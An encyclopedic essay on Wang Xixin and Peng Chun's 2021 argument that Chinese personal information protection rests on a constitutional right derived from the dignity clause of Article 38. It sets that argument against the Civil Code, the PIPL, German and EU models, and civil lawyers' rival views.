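# Wang Xixin and Peng Chun on the constitutional basis of China's personal information law

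## China's constitution, Civil Code and data protection law before the dispute

"The Constitutional Foundation of the Legal System of Personal Information Protection" (个人信息保护法律体系的宪法基础) is a 2021 article by Wang Xixin and Peng Chun, two public lawyers at Peking University, in issue 3 of the Tsinghua Law Journal. They argued that China's rules on personal data rest on a fundamental right, which people hold under the constitution and primarily against the state, and that a private-law right alone is not a sufficient basis for those rules. Wang works on administrative law and once served as deputy chief judge in the administrative tribunal of the Supreme People's Court, according to his Peking University staff profile, *WANG Xixin*. Peking University Law School's *彭錞* lists Peng's fields as constitutional, administrative, land and information law.

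The article came out after the Civil Code, which has a chapter on privacy and personal information, took effect on 1 January 2021. The legislature was still working on a general data protection statute, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which it adopted on 20 August 2021. Participants in the debate disagreed about which part of the law the protection of personal information comes from, though few doubted that the law should protect it. The answer affects how freely a company may use data and what a citizen can demand of a government office that holds a file on her.

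### Three articles of the constitution

Lawyers seeking a constitutional basis for data protection cite three articles of the present constitution, which dates from 1982. The drafting reports that accompany the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), the official text of the PIPL, cite the same three articles as grounds for the late insertion of the words "in accordance with the Constitution".

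Since a 2004 amendment, Article 33 has provided that the state respects and protects human rights. The provision doesn't list those rights, and constitutional scholars use it as a general clause that can cover rights the constitution doesn't mention. But Zhang Xiang (2022), in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, an article on whether the constitution supports a right to personal information, found the clause too abstract to set limits for anyone who handles data.

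Article 38 of the constitution makes the personal dignity of citizens inviolable and forbids insulting, defaming or falsely accusing them by any means. The drafters included dignity in response to the Cultural Revolution, according to a Cambridge University Press chapter on personal dignity under Chinese law. The Chinese term, 人格尊严, shares its first half with 人格权 (personality rights), the civil-law term for rights that protect the person, such as those to name, likeness, reputation and privacy. This overlap probably helps explain why the clause is familiar to both civil and constitutional lawyers. China Daily's public explainer *What is right of personal dignity?* (2017) lists privacy alongside reputation, name and portrait, though Article 38 does not mention privacy.

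Article 40 protects the freedom and secrecy of correspondence. Only public security organs and procuratorates may inspect correspondence, for state security or a criminal investigation, and they must follow legal procedures. This is the most precise of the three articles but also the narrowest, because much of the information that banks, hospitals and apps hold about a person never passed through correspondence. An older English translation, the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2008), has "privacy of correspondence", but the Chinese word, 秘密, means secrecy.

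The terms "privacy" (隐私) and "personal information" (个人信息) do not appear in any of these articles. *A Constitutional View of Privacy Rights in China* (2020), a commentary by two practising lawyers for the UIA, an international lawyers' association, adds that no authoritative source explains what "personal dignity" means in practice. Anyone who claims a constitutional right over personal data therefore has to derive it by interpretation.

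### A constitution outside the courtroom

Unlike American and German courts, Chinese courts do not enforce such a right by striking down statutes, and traditionally they do not cite the constitution in their judgments. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, supervises the constitution's enforcement, and its Standing Committee, the smaller body that sits between the annual sessions, interprets the constitution (UN Women, *Constitution of the People's Republic of China 1982, as amended to 2018*). The Standing Committee can also annul government regulations that contravene the constitution. In theory the Congress could overturn a statute as well, but UIA's two lawyers observed that by 2020 it had never done so.

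In 2001 the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation that relied on the constitution in a civil suit by Qi Yuling, whose former classmate had used her name to take up her place at a vocational school. Scholars hoped this would begin a "judicialization" of the constitution, in which judges would apply its rights directly. One of them, Jiang Ming'an, said at the time that the constitution had sat packed away on a high shelf for decades. The Court withdrew the interpretation in 2008, and the discussion largely ended.

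That leaves legislation and its interpretation to give effect to constitutional rights. Article 40, which protects correspondence, is an example. The Criminal Law punishes anyone who hides, destroys or unlawfully opens another person's letter, in serious cases with up to a year in prison. The Postal Law repeats the constitutional wording but adds exceptions for the security organs. The lawyers writing for UIA see a pattern in which a statute that implements a constitutional right may add protections but will probably also limit the right.

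According to Zhang, legislators have recently paid more attention to the constitution. In 2018 the Congress's Law Committee became the Constitution and Law Committee, and its reports on bills began to discuss the constitutional provisions behind them. When China moved in 2021 from "controlling" the size of its population to "adjusting" it, the committee explained at length how the change fitted Article 25. A constitutional basis for data protection would likewise affect what the committee asks of a bill and how officials, judges and scholars interpret the statute afterwards, but it would not by itself give anyone grounds to sue.

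### A right to privacy, and "protection" for personal information

Protection developed slowly, first through private law. Zhou Hanhua (2020), in *个人信息保护的法律定位*, a study of where data protection belongs in the legal system, goes back to a 1956 decision that let courts close hearings on 阴私, roughly "shameful secrets". In 1981 the Supreme People's Court still explained the word as referring to sexual conduct and crimes of insulting women. The neutral word for privacy, 隐私, entered a statute in 1982. Li (2020), in *Information Privacy Protection in the New Chinese Civil Code*, describes how judges then protected privacy as part of reputation, later as an interest of its own and finally as a right.

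Legal protection of personal information developed separately. Gao Fuping (2018), in *个人信息保护*, dates national protection from December 2012, when the Standing Committee declared that the state protects electronic information that identifies citizens or concerns their privacy. A revised consumer law and the Cybersecurity Law followed. Zhou complains that these measures all put duties on those who hold data but avoided the question of what entitlement those duties served.

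The first draft of China's General Provisions of Civil Law, in June 2016, had no provision on personal information. That August, Xu Yuyu, an eighteen-year-old from Shandong, died after telephone fraudsters who had bought her leaked details stole the money for her university fees. The second draft, that autumn, included an article on personal information, which became Article 111 of the law that the National People's Congress passed in 2017.

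Zhou thinks the haste shows in the wording of Article 111. The article provides that a natural person's personal information "is protected by law" and forbids its illegal collection, use, sale and disclosure, but it does not use the character for "right", 权. Article 110, by contrast, lists rights by name, from life and health to reputation and privacy. On the wording alone, personal information is something less than a right. But Article 111 is in a chapter titled "Civil Rights", and prominent civil lawyers disagree about whether it creates a right.

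The label matters because civil law in the German tradition treats a right and a protected interest differently. A right gives its holder a defined claim against everyone, so anyone who interferes with it has to justify doing so. The law protects an interest only against certain kinds of harm, and the holder typically has to show that the other side broke a specific duty or behaved badly in some other way the law recognises. If people have a full right over their personal information, others need consent by default to use it. If they have a protected interest, others may use the information within legal limits, which leaves more room for business and research. The distinction was never this clear, however. Zhang points out that the drafters of the German Civil Code classed life, body, health and freedom as interests but gave them the same protection in tort as ownership.

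China's drafters also wavered over whether to recognise a right to personal information. One internal draft of the Civil Code had a chapter on the "right to privacy and right to personal information", but the article under that heading kept the old wording, without the second "right". The Code that the Congress adopted in May 2020 uses "right to privacy and protection of personal information", and Articles 1032 to 1039 likewise call only privacy a right. Article 1032 gives natural persons a right to privacy, which covers the peace of their private lives and the spaces, activities and information they do not want others to know. Article 1033 lists forbidden intrusions.

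Article 1034 repeats that the law protects personal information, which it defines as any recorded information that can identify a particular person, alone or in combination with other information, such as a date of birth or the person's whereabouts. Where the information is also private, the privacy rules take precedence. The next two articles set the conditions for processing, including consent, and specify when those who process data are not liable. Article 1037 lets people consult and copy their information and ask for its correction or deletion. The last two articles require those who process data to keep it secure and state bodies to keep it confidential.

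The Civil Code lets a person demand access, correction and deletion, but the relevant chapter avoids the word "right" for what underlies these demands. Li finds two independent personality rights in the Code, while Mei Xiaying (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护*, finds a personality interest. Liu Junchen of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, introducing the PIPL draft in October 2020, told legislators that the Code had made the legal protection of personal information "an important civil right", a description the Code's drafters had been unwilling to use.

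### The Personal Information Protection Law

The PIPL has 74 articles. It covers any information, electronic or not, that relates to an identified or identifiable person, except anonymous data. It applies to processing inside China, and to processing abroad that is meant to offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. It does not apply to processing for personal or household affairs. Most of its duties fall on the information handler, meaning any person or organisation, including a state organ, that independently decides why and how to process personal information.

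A handler needs one of seven legal grounds to process personal information. The first is consent, and others include the needs of a contract with the person, a statutory duty and a public health emergency. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as biometric, medical and location data. Information is sensitive if its leak or illegal use would easily harm a person's safety, property or "personal dignity", the same phrase as in Article 38 of the constitution.

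Chapter 4 gives individuals the right to know about and decide on the processing of their information, and to restrict or refuse it unless another law provides otherwise. They may also see and copy the data, have it corrected, have it moved to another handler under certain conditions or deleted in listed cases, and ask the handler to explain its rules. A handler that refuses a request must give reasons, and the individual can sue.

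Public authorities do much of the enforcement. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), China has no single data protection regulator; the Cyberspace Administration coordinates, and other ministries and agencies enforce the law in their own sectors. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. People who suffer damage can also claim compensation, and the handler has to prove that it was not at fault.

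Chapter 4 looks like a list of private claims, while the fines are ordinary administrative law. The drafters were cautious about defining the underlying entitlement. Article 2 protects "personal information rights and interests" (个人信息权益), a term that combines the two civil-law categories. Liu had said beforehand that the draft would leave the necessary room on theoretical questions still in dispute.

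### Holding back and stepping in

Private law mostly governs relations between formal equals, while fundamental rights first concern the individual's relation to the state. In German constitutional doctrine, on which Chinese scholars draw heavily, a fundamental right has two functions. As a defensive right, it lets the individual resist state interference. If a police bureau compiles a database of everyone who enters a district, for example, a person in it can object that the state has no authority to do so. A fundamental right also gives the state a duty to protect, under which it must pass statutes, set up regulators and provide remedies so that a platform or a data broker does not inflict the harm instead. This duty rests on the doctrine of an objective value order, which holds that fundamental rights guide the whole legal system, including private law.

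In a 1983 case about the national census, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to informational self-determination from human dignity and the free development of personality. The court conceived of it as a defensive right against the state. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has since given the protection of personal data its own article, separate from privacy. Cai Peiru (2021), in *欧盟法上的个人数据受保护权研究*, studied EU court decisions from 2010 to 2020 and found that the right to privacy obliges the state to stay out of private life, whereas the right to data protection depends mainly on the state establishing common rules, supervision and remedies.

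Chinese scholars could read their own law as following either model or neither. Wang Qinghua's *个人信息权的体系化解释* (2022) sorts the writing before the PIPL into a private-law approach, a public-law approach and a third that combines them. In *数字时代的身份构建及其法律保障*, Lu Qing, writing after the statute was adopted in August 2021, thought it might still be unclear what the law protects when it protects personal information. By then a person in China could ask a company to delete her data, complain to a regulator and go to court, but it remained unsettled what kind of right, if any, these rules served.

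## Wang and Peng's argument for a constitutional right to have personal information protected

Wang first made the argument alone, in "The State's Duty to Protect Personal Information" (个人信息国家保护义务及展开), published in the first 2021 issue of China Legal Science. His article with Peng followed a few months later. In November, just after the PIPL took effect, Wang published a paper on individuals' rights against handlers. Its English version is *The Bundle of Personal Information Rights from the Perspective of State Protection* (2022).

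Peng co-wrote only the Tsinghua Law Journal article, and the account of it here is second-hand. It relies on Zhang Xiang, who cites the article at page 7 (in a footnote that names only Wang), pages 16–17 and page 24. Put together, the three texts give an argument in six steps:

1. Individuals and large handlers are so unequal in knowledge, technology and power that a law built for equal parties fits them badly.
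2. Exclusive control by the individual is the wrong model, because personal information also has social uses and consent gives people little real choice.
3. The foundation should be a fundamental right to have personal information protected (个人信息受保护权), which comes from the personal dignity clause.
4. That right obliges the state to refrain from harmful processing and also to protect people from harm by others.
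5. The rights to know, decide, access, correct and delete are tools that the state gives individuals for checking handlers. They are not parts of a private right that people already had.
6. Civil, administrative and criminal law are branches of one protective system.

Zhang cites the joint article in connection with the dignity clause, the idea that individual rights are means to an end, and the unifying role of a constitutional right. The evidence for the points about power, control and the state's duty comes from papers that Wang wrote alone.

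### Unequal parties and "data power"

"Data power" (数据权力) is Wang's term, from the China Legal Science paper, for the advantage platforms have over the people whose data they hold. Zhang describes the imbalance as one of organisation, information, technology and power, and thinks it gives platforms something close to public authority. A ride-hailing passenger formally has a contract with another private party, but she can't see what the company infers from her trips or bargain over the terms. The company also processes the data of millions of others in the same way, so a bad practice affects far more people than the one passenger.

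Wang describes the problem well, but the inequality between the parties does not establish the need for a fundamental right. It is a reason not to leave data to ordinary contract and tort law, but a legislature could correct it by statute without recognising any such right. Private law has dealt with unequal parties before, for instance in employment and consumer contracts, and the PIPL's requirement that a handler prove it was not at fault is itself a rule of civil liability.

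Wang Yuan's study of data power, *数据权力视野下个人信息保护的趋向* (2022), starts from the same imbalance but concludes that giving people more rights has done little to reduce it. Wang Yuan would instead centre the law on limiting handlers' power over data and algorithms.

### Why not control?

Civil lawyers such as Wang Liming and Yang Lixin see the right to personal information as exclusive, meaning that the individual decides who may collect the information and what they may do with it. Wang Xixin objects to this view in two of his solo papers. In the Bundle paper, he writes that the view "somewhat misinterprets" the nature and function of the individual's rights. In *The Three-level Frame and Protection Mechanism of Personal Information Rights and Interests*, he says that data protection exists to regulate the risks of processing and to prevent and remedy the harm, not to secure the individual's control.

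Gao Fuping had made a large part of this argument in 2018. He traced the idea of individual control to a European concern with dignity and an American concern with liberty, and thought both traditions had overlooked how much other people need information about a person. People use it to identify themselves and form ties, and society uses it to recognise and deal with them. Gao wanted Chinese legislation to move from individual control to "social control", which would balance the person's interests against those of society.

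Zhang also argues that the analogy between personal information and property fails from the start. On the classical view, an owner may control a thing because her own labour and will went into it, whereas personal information mostly arises in dealings with others (a record of a purchase needs a seller as well as a buyer). He is just as critical of notice and consent, in which a handler announces its terms and the user agrees to them. Often the user can only accept or give up the service. Even a careful user can judge only the direct risk of handing over one item, such as an address, and not the cumulative risk as the company combines it with thousands of others. Yet Zhang concedes that nobody has found a full replacement for consent, and the PIPL keeps it as the first of its legal grounds.

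These points are good arguments against ownership, but they don't rule out a more limited private right, as Zhu Zhen (2022) observes in *捍卫权利模式*, a defence of the rights model. Zhu accepts that personal information has a public side but denies that this counts against rights as such, because some public interests are reasons to have rights.

Rejecting control also doesn't decide whether the right belongs in the constitution. Zhou Hanhua moves data protection out of traditional civil law but still calls its core a "right to control personal information", a new right under public law. Zheng Xianjun's 2024 article on the constitutional logic of data rights, *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑*, goes further and defends a fundamental right that includes ownership and disposal of one's data. A scholar can therefore accept a public-law or constitutional foundation and keep control. If Wang and Peng's second step succeeds,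 it settles the content of their right, but the right's constitutional rank needs a separate argument.

### From dignity to a fundamental right

According to Zhang, Wang's central proposal, at page 145 of the China Legal Science paper, is that lawyers should base data protection on a fundamental right instead of a civil right. The joint article, at page 24, bases that right on Article 38. Wang and Peng's term adds 受保护 ("to receive protection") to 个人信息权 ("right to personal information"), so the holder can claim protection for the information but does not own it.

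Zhang explains that dignity is at stake because processing repeatedly identifies people, and companies and offices then use the results to make decisions about them. The person risks becoming an object, a profile that others act on. He reports a common view among Chinese scholars that people should be safe from prying, control, discrimination and exploitation when others process their data.

Wang's three-level article makes this more specific by listing four interests under a fundamental right centred on dignity: autonomy, a quiet life, fair treatment and the security of information. The list covers cases that protecting secrecy alone would not. For example, a shop's algorithm that charges loyal customers more may treat them unfairly even if every fact it uses is accurate and no secret has been revealed. The list is Wang's alone and should not be attributed to Peng.

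The text of Article 38 poses a harder problem for the derivation. A broker who sells accurate purchase records commits none of the wrongs listed in its second sentence, such as insult and defamation. The derivation works only if the first sentence, on dignity itself, is a general guarantee and the second merely prohibits the gravest violations. Zhang reads the article this way, but he points out that constitutional scholars have not agreed on a standard for judging lesser interferences with dignity, which would include most data processing.

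The choice of Article 38 is not very controversial. Zhang thinks it should be beyond dispute, although he would leave data from correspondence under Article 40. The civil lawyer Zhang Xinbao (2021), in *論個人資訊權益的構造*, an article on the structure of personal information rights, also names dignity first among the interests at stake. This agreement gives Wang and Peng only limited support, because personality rights in private law protect dignity too. A civil lawyer can accept everything they say about Article 38 and still regard the resulting right as a private one.

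### The German and European models

German law uses the same clauses for both purposes. Articles 1 and 2(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protect dignity and the free development of personality. German lawyers derived a general personality right in private law from these articles, with the help of the Civil Code. The 1983 census judgment rests on the same two articles. Zhang recalls that Germany had already passed a federal data protection act in 1977, largely because the public was wary of the big databases government offices were building.

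The German model does not fully fit China, because China's constitution has no clause on the free development of personality. Zhang addresses this by treating free development as part of the meaning of dignity. He also doubts that the German approach amounts to control over personal information. In the Lebach case, which concerned press reporting about an individual, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the personality right does not give people a general power to forbid disclosures about themselves. The court's test was how far the report would hamper the individual's development.

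The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is a closer parallel. Wang and Peng's term is almost the same as Cai Peiru's term for the right in Article 8 of the Charter, 个人数据受保护权, with "information" in place of "data". Cai finds a two-stage test in the EU judgments. The court first applies the right to privacy in Article 7, asking what the data mean for the person's individuality, and uses the answer to separate private life from the powers of the state and the freedom of third parties. It then applies Article 8 to how the data are processed where one party is much stronger than the other, so that the processing is transparent, accurate, fair and accountable.

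Suppose a government wants phone companies to hand over location records. Under Article 7, the court would ask whether such records reveal so much about people's lives that the state may not have them, or may have them only for very good reasons. If some access is allowed, the court would ask under Article 8 who may see the records, how people can correct errors and who supervises the system.

Cai calls the protection under Article 8 procedural and says it adds no substantive freedom. If she is right, a Chinese right modelled on Article 8 alone could regulate how information is processed without placing any processing off limits. In the EU, Article 7 places some processing off limits, and in Wang and Peng's interpretation dignity would have to do so. Cai advises China to recognise two substantive entitlements, a fundamental right to have personal information protected and a civil-law interest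 in that information, and to read the individual rights in the PIPL as procedural.

It is uncertain how the joint article separates privacy from data protection, because none of Zhang's three citations concerns that point. Wang's three-level article treats privacy, like reputation, as a civil-law entitlement that processing may damage. A hospital violates a patient's privacy if it publishes her diagnosis, but it can also harm her without revealing anything, by keeping an inaccurate file on her and refusing to correct it. In this scheme, privacy is one of the things that data protection guards and cannot be its foundation.

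Others distinguish privacy from personal information protection more sharply. Wang Yuan holds that ordinary social dealings between equals determine what is private, whereas data protection responds to a difference in power between a handler and an individual. Zhou thinks the two are fundamentally different institutions and blames much of the confusion in civil legislation on placing them side by side.

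### What the state owes

The argument depends most on the state's duty to protect. Unequal power and weak consent are reasons to regulate, but they don't oblige a legislature to do so. If Article 38 gives only a defensive right, it restrains the police and the tax office but leaves companies to private law. Civil lawyers could accept such a right and keep their own theory for everything else. The fundamental right can be the basis of the whole system only if it also requires the state to protect people from companies.

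Wang put this duty in the title of his first paper. In the Bundle paper, he says individual rights result from the state's obligation "to actively protect and empower individuals". Zhang extends the duty to the legislature, so in his view making the PIPL was itself an act of protection.

The PIPL fits this argument only partly. Its second chapter has a section on processing by state organs, and a later chapter covers the authorities that supervise handlers, so the state appears as both a possible offender and a protector. But Article 1 also gives the law the purpose of promoting the reasonable use of personal information. A duty to protect individuals doesn't explain why the state should encourage others to use their data, so that aim needs another justification, such as the social value of information that Gao stressed.

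Zhang says that the duty leaves the legislature wide discretion over private law, including the choice between full rights and protected interests. A constitutional foundation therefore can't settle the dispute among civil lawyers about what Article 111 created, because it requires adequate protection, which a legislature could provide in several ways.

Zheng's objection is more worrying. She argues that when scholars treat data rights only as objective norms and duties of the state, they lose the power of a fundamental right to resist the state. Wang's proposal doesn't have to have this result, since in legal doctrine a fundamental right also protects people against the state. But his emphasis is still open to her criticism, because his summary of the Bundle paper describes the state as granting rights and regulating handlers without mentioning that the state may be the handler most in need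 of restraint. Li Haiping, in *个人信息国家保护义务理论的反思与重塑*, raises a different objection, denying that the state's duty to protect personal information can explain why private handlers bear duties under public law.

### Rights as tools

The joint article and the Bundle paper appear to differ on what the individual's rights are for. Zhang cites pages 16–17 of the joint article when he describes these rights as means by which people preserve their free personality and self-determination. In the Bundle paper, which Wang wrote alone, he calls them "a means and a tool of protection granted to individuals by the state". The rights are a means to an end in both descriptions, but only the Bundle paper clearly makes the state their source.

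According to Wang, individuals can use the rights to check a handler, and the state can use them as part of its strategy for regulating handlers. For example, a woman who asks a lender for her file may find a mistake that no inspector would have noticed. Wang wants the law to apply the rights in a way that helps people know what is happening, take part and negotiate, and that divides rights and duties reasonably between them and the handlers.

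The difference matters in practice when a legislature wants to change one of the rights. If deletion is part of a private right that people already hold, lawmakers who narrow it must justify taking something away from them, whereas if it is a tool, lawmakers can ask how well it works and may replace it with something better. The tool theory makes it easier to accept Zhang's suggestion that, once a company has people's data, encryption and the removal of identifying details may do more for them than access or deletion.

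The heading of the PIPL's fourth chapter supports Wang's view, because it refers to the individual's rights "in personal information processing activities" (在个人信息处理活动中的权利). The rights apply against someone who processes data, and the heading doesn't suggest any general control over information. But it doesn't show where the rights come from. Zhang Xinbao also separates the underlying interests, such as dignity and safety, from the rights to consent, access, correct and delete that protect them, yet he allows the individual some control over data that a handler has lawfully obtained. A civil lawyer can therefore agree that the rights are protective without accepting that the state grants them.

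Zhu objects that a right to have information protected is only indirect. It requires the state or the law to provide protection but leaves the form open. It also lacks what philosophers of law call a directed duty, which is owed to a particular person who can demand its performance. For Zhu, the power to make that demand is what secures dignity and freedom. The PIPL weakens the objection, because an individual can make a request to the handler and sue if it refuses. But that claim comes from the statute. If the legislature repealed it, Wang and Peng's right would still entitle her to some form of adequate protection, but not necessarily to this claim.

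The EU Charter is an awkward precedent here because Article 8 itself includes the rights of access and rectification. In Europe, these are therefore part of the fundamental right, not just tools that a legislature has chosen. Wang could reply that the duty to protect prevents China's legislature from leaving people without any effective tools. That seems right, but the duty doesn't give any particular tool constitutional protection.

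### One system, several branches

Zhang cites page 7 of the joint article for the claim that data protection needs a constitutional right as its "conceptual foundation". Data protection has to combine administrative, civil and criminal law, and he thinks a right that ranks above all three can coordinate their use. For example, if a company sells customer records, a regulator may order it to stop, customers who suffered damage may claim compensation, and the regulator may pass the case on if it suspects a crime. Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law makes infringing citizens' personal information a separate offence.

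Wang's article divides the protection of personal information among three levels of law. The constitution identifies the interests that processing can endanger. Administrative law gives individuals rights against handlers and lets public regulators control risks before they cause harm. Civil liability begins when processing has damaged privacy, reputation or another civil-law entitlement. The scheme favours regulators over courts, which makes sense for risks spread thinly over millions of people, few of whom would ever sue.

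It is less clear that this order needs a fundamental right at the top. Mei Xiaying also worries that a focus on private interests will crowd out the public aims of data protection, and proposes controlling social risk as a main principle for interpreting the PIPL. That shared regulatory purpose could also coordinate the branches. But a fundamental right would also oblige regulators and legislators not to abandon protection merely because it had become expensive or inconvenient.

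The common foundation also does not determine which branch should act in a given case. Zhang notes that the PIPL lets people sue over a refused request under Article 50 and also sets up public supervision in Chapter 6, and he finds that the division of labour between the two still needs work. Wang prefers regulators, so under his approach most complaints would go to them first. But Article 50 allows someone who is refused access to her own file to go straight to court, even though she may have suffered no damage that civil law recognises.

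## The civil-law case, and which law comes first

Most civil lawyers accept that personal dignity is a reason to protect data. They disagree with Wang Xixin and Peng about which law gives people an enforceable right to dignity, and many think the Civil Code had done so before the PIPL existed.

The best argument for the civil-law view is that civil rights bind companies directly. Chinese courts do not traditionally apply the constitution, so a fundamental right protects a customer against a company only once the legislature has passed a statute. The Civil Code's claims to access, correction and deletion were in force ten months before the PIPL.

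Civil lawyers also rely on people's readiness to sue. Ding Xiaodong (2018) set out their reasoning in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路*, a critique of private-law protection. The civil lawyers argued that the existing statutes were scattered and mostly stated duties without liability for breaching them, whereas individuals have a strong motive to defend their own interests. Even Mei Xiaying, who would rather regulate risk, grants that private claims can make up for the limited capacity of enforcement agencies.

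On what exactly a person has, though, civil lawyers disagree with one another almost as much as with Wang and Peng.

### Control, right or protected interest

Wang Liming and Yang Lixin make the largest claim, defending exclusive control over personal information. According to Zhang Xiang, Yang even calls the right absolute. Yang also argued that Article 111 must have created a right, because no foreign legal system protects personal information as a mere interest. Wang was less consistent about the article. Zhou Hanhua points out that a 2017 paper Wang co-wrote found an independent right in it, while a commentary Wang edited the same year found no specific personality right there.

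Wang Cheng, a civil lawyer at Peking University, also wants a full right with individual control, but he starts from the danger of technology. His *Selection of a Model for Civil Law Protection of Personal Information* (2021) describes modern technology as an alienating force and the individual as the weakest party in the relationship. He complains that Chinese legislation on the subject had too much public law and too little private law. He rejects both indirect protection and the protected-interest model, and thinks a right would fit easily among the existing personality rights.

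Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defends a right to personal information because he wants people to use data more. In *论个人信息权的构建及其体系化*, an article on how to construct the right, Shen (2021) argues that information exists to be used. As long as it is unclear who is entitled to what, whoever already holds the most data can keep extending that advantage. A defined right would let people agree to uses on known terms.

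Cheng Xiao draws the opposite conclusion from the same concern. He holds that people have neither an absolute right over their information nor a right to control it, only an interest that the law protects, because anything stronger would hold back the flow of data and new technology. The general theory behind this position is that a right is only one tool for protecting an interest, as the civil lawyer Fang Xinjun puts it in a passage that Zhang Xiang quotes. A legislature can also impose duties on other people, and a new interest may be too indefinite to support a right.

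Like Wang Xixin, Zhang Xinbao separates the underlying interests from the rights that protect them, but he places both inside a private entitlement. The core of that entitlement is the fundamental rights that misuse of data could harm. Mei doubts that a private entitlement can cover all this, since data protection also guards public order, which belongs to no individual.

The PIPL's wording doesn't settle the matter. Article 2 speaks of "rights and interests", yet Chapter 4 repeatedly states that the individual "has the right" to do something. Shen explains this by treating access, correction and deletion as powers of one underlying right, much as use and disposal are powers of ownership. He borrows a test from the German jurist Karl Larenz, who distinguished rights from mere powers by their importance and whether they can be transferred separately. A power to delete has no meaning apart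 from the person whose data it concerns, so under this test it is not a separate right.

The argument shows only that deletion depends on something else, which could be a constitutional right or a statutory duty as easily as a private right. Transferability is also an awkward test here, because the Civil Code forbids people to transfer personality rights.

The protected-interest view also has a problem. While the Code was still a draft, Zhou objected that it gave people rights in their name and likeness, which are both personal information, but treated biometric data, which can identify someone more reliably than a name, as only an interest. He also asked how people could have powers of consent, access and deletion over something they had no right to. Shen asks nearly the same question to support a civil right, while Zhou uses it to support a new right under public law. Their shared point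 is a good reason to recognise some right, but it doesn't show which branch of law that right belongs to.

### How the constitution entered Article 1

The first two drafts of the PIPL did not mention the constitution in Article 1. The words "in accordance with the Constitution" appeared only at the third reading, in August 2021, after Wang Xixin's solo article and the joint article had come out.

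Zhang Xiang quotes the Constitution and Law Committee's explanation for the addition. Some Standing Committee members, members of the public and experts had proposed it. They cited the constitutional provisions on human rights, personal dignity and correspondence, and said that the new law mattered for protecting dignity and other rights and interests. The committee agreed and recommended the addition.

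This is the best official evidence for a constitutional basis. The committee connected data protection to fundamental rights without going through the Civil Code. But it named three provisions and did not choose among them or explain what each contributes. Zhang Xiang takes this as a sign of hesitation, since by then the committee was giving fuller constitutional reasons for other bills. The committee also had reason to add the words as a precaution, because leaving them out of earlier bills had led to disputes over whether those bills were constitutional.

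Nor does the phrase show that a statute lies outside private law. Article 1 of the Civil Code contains it too.

The timing doesn't prove that Wang and Peng influenced the change. The committee did not name the experts, and other scholars had been arguing for a fundamental right for years (Zhang Xiang cites an article from 2012). The committee's reasons also differ from those in the joint article, which bases the right on Article 38 alone. Lawmakers did not adopt Wang and Peng's proposed right either. Shen notes that both earlier drafts and the final text kept "rights and interests", even though the third draft made other substantive changes, such as adding a right to move one's data to another handler.

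### A special law or the basic law of its field?

A special statute normally prevails over a general one where they conflict, and the general one fills the gaps. In slides on the PIPL, *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, Wang Liming applies this relationship to the Civil Code and the PIPL's private-law rules. The claim does not cover the PIPL's fines or regulators' powers. Wang Liming and Ding Xiaodong (2021), in *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用*, call the Code the PIPL's "foundational law" and want courts to apply the two together.

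The civil lawyers have two good points. The full National People's Congress passed the Civil Code, whereas its Standing Committee passed the PIPL. When Article 69 of the PIPL makes a handler liable in tort, a court also needs general tort law to decide questions such as causation.

Before the PIPL was passed, Zhou had argued that it should be the basic law of its own field. Legislatures usually create new kinds of rights, such as those of consumers, in separate statutes, and civil law then adds compensation. Also, while everyone must respect a neighbour's privacy, data protection law is aimed at organisations that process information systematically. After the third reading, Zhou took the reference to the constitution as confirmation of this view. Wang Xixin also rejects a civil-law foundation.

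The dispute affects the order of application less than the labels suggest. In 2020, Zhou proposed a fallback in case the Code's chapter could not be changed. It would treat the Code as the older, general, private law and the PIPL as the newer, special, public one, so the PIPL would apply first and the Code would apply where the PIPL has no rule. Wang Liming's approach gives the same order wherever the PIPL has a private-law rule.

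They can still disagree about what fills a gap. Article 995 of the Code lets people whose personality rights are violated demand that the violation stop, and Article 997 lets a court order this at once if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. According to Mei, most scholars would extend these remedies to personal information. He cites Zhou among the sceptics, who worry that courts would step in too early and duplicate the regulators' work. Extending the remedies is routine if the Code is the foundation, but needs to be justified if the PIPL is a separate public-law system.

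### Is control workable?

The main public-law criticisms of control date from 2018, before the Code and the PIPL. Ding argued that a private right against everyone would protect people both too much and too little.

The right would protect people too much because ordinary conversation includes information about others, who would rarely consent to sharing anything unflattering. Taken literally, it would make gossip unlawful. It would also protect people too little because hardly anyone uses the control that consent is supposed to provide. Ding cited a 2006 study in which only 20 per cent of respondents read privacy notices most of the time, and another in which 4.5 per cent always read them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American would need 244 hours a year to read the notices of every website she visited. Ding also thought that clearer notices would not let people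 foresee later risks, such as the sale of their records to another firm.

Gao Fuping argued against the idea that information about a person belongs to her. Even the right to one's name does not stop someone else from having the same name. A record that someone bought slimming cream is about the buyer, but in his view that alone gives her no control over it.

Gao also found that private law had done little to enforce consent. Regulators were already issuing fines, such as one of 500,000 yuan against a Shanghai financial company in 2015, but it was still unclear whether using data without consent was a tort. Zhu Ye sued the search company Baidu for tracking her browsing with cookies and showing her matching advertisements. She won at first instance, but the appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the cookie data were not personal information and that implied consent was enough.

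Civil lawyers have several replies, one of which is that a right need not mean domination. Zhu Hu, whom Zhang Xiang quotes, sees a personality right as a right to respect or self-determination, which can exclude others without treating part of the person as her property. Shen cites Ye Mingyi, who gives thirteen reasons for recognising a right to personal information and denies that it would stop the exchange of information. Wang Cheng treats the individual's weakness as a reason to strengthen her position.

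The objection about gossip does not defeat a private right under the PIPL, because the law exempts personal and household affairs and lets handlers rely on grounds other than consent. But these exceptions weaken Wang Liming and Yang's position, because each one makes the right less like exclusive control and more like the protected interest that Cheng defends.

None of these replies deals with the unread notices. Calling the entitlement a right won't make people read more notices or help them foresee what a data broker will do. A right is more useful later, when someone knows what has happened and wants a company to stop.

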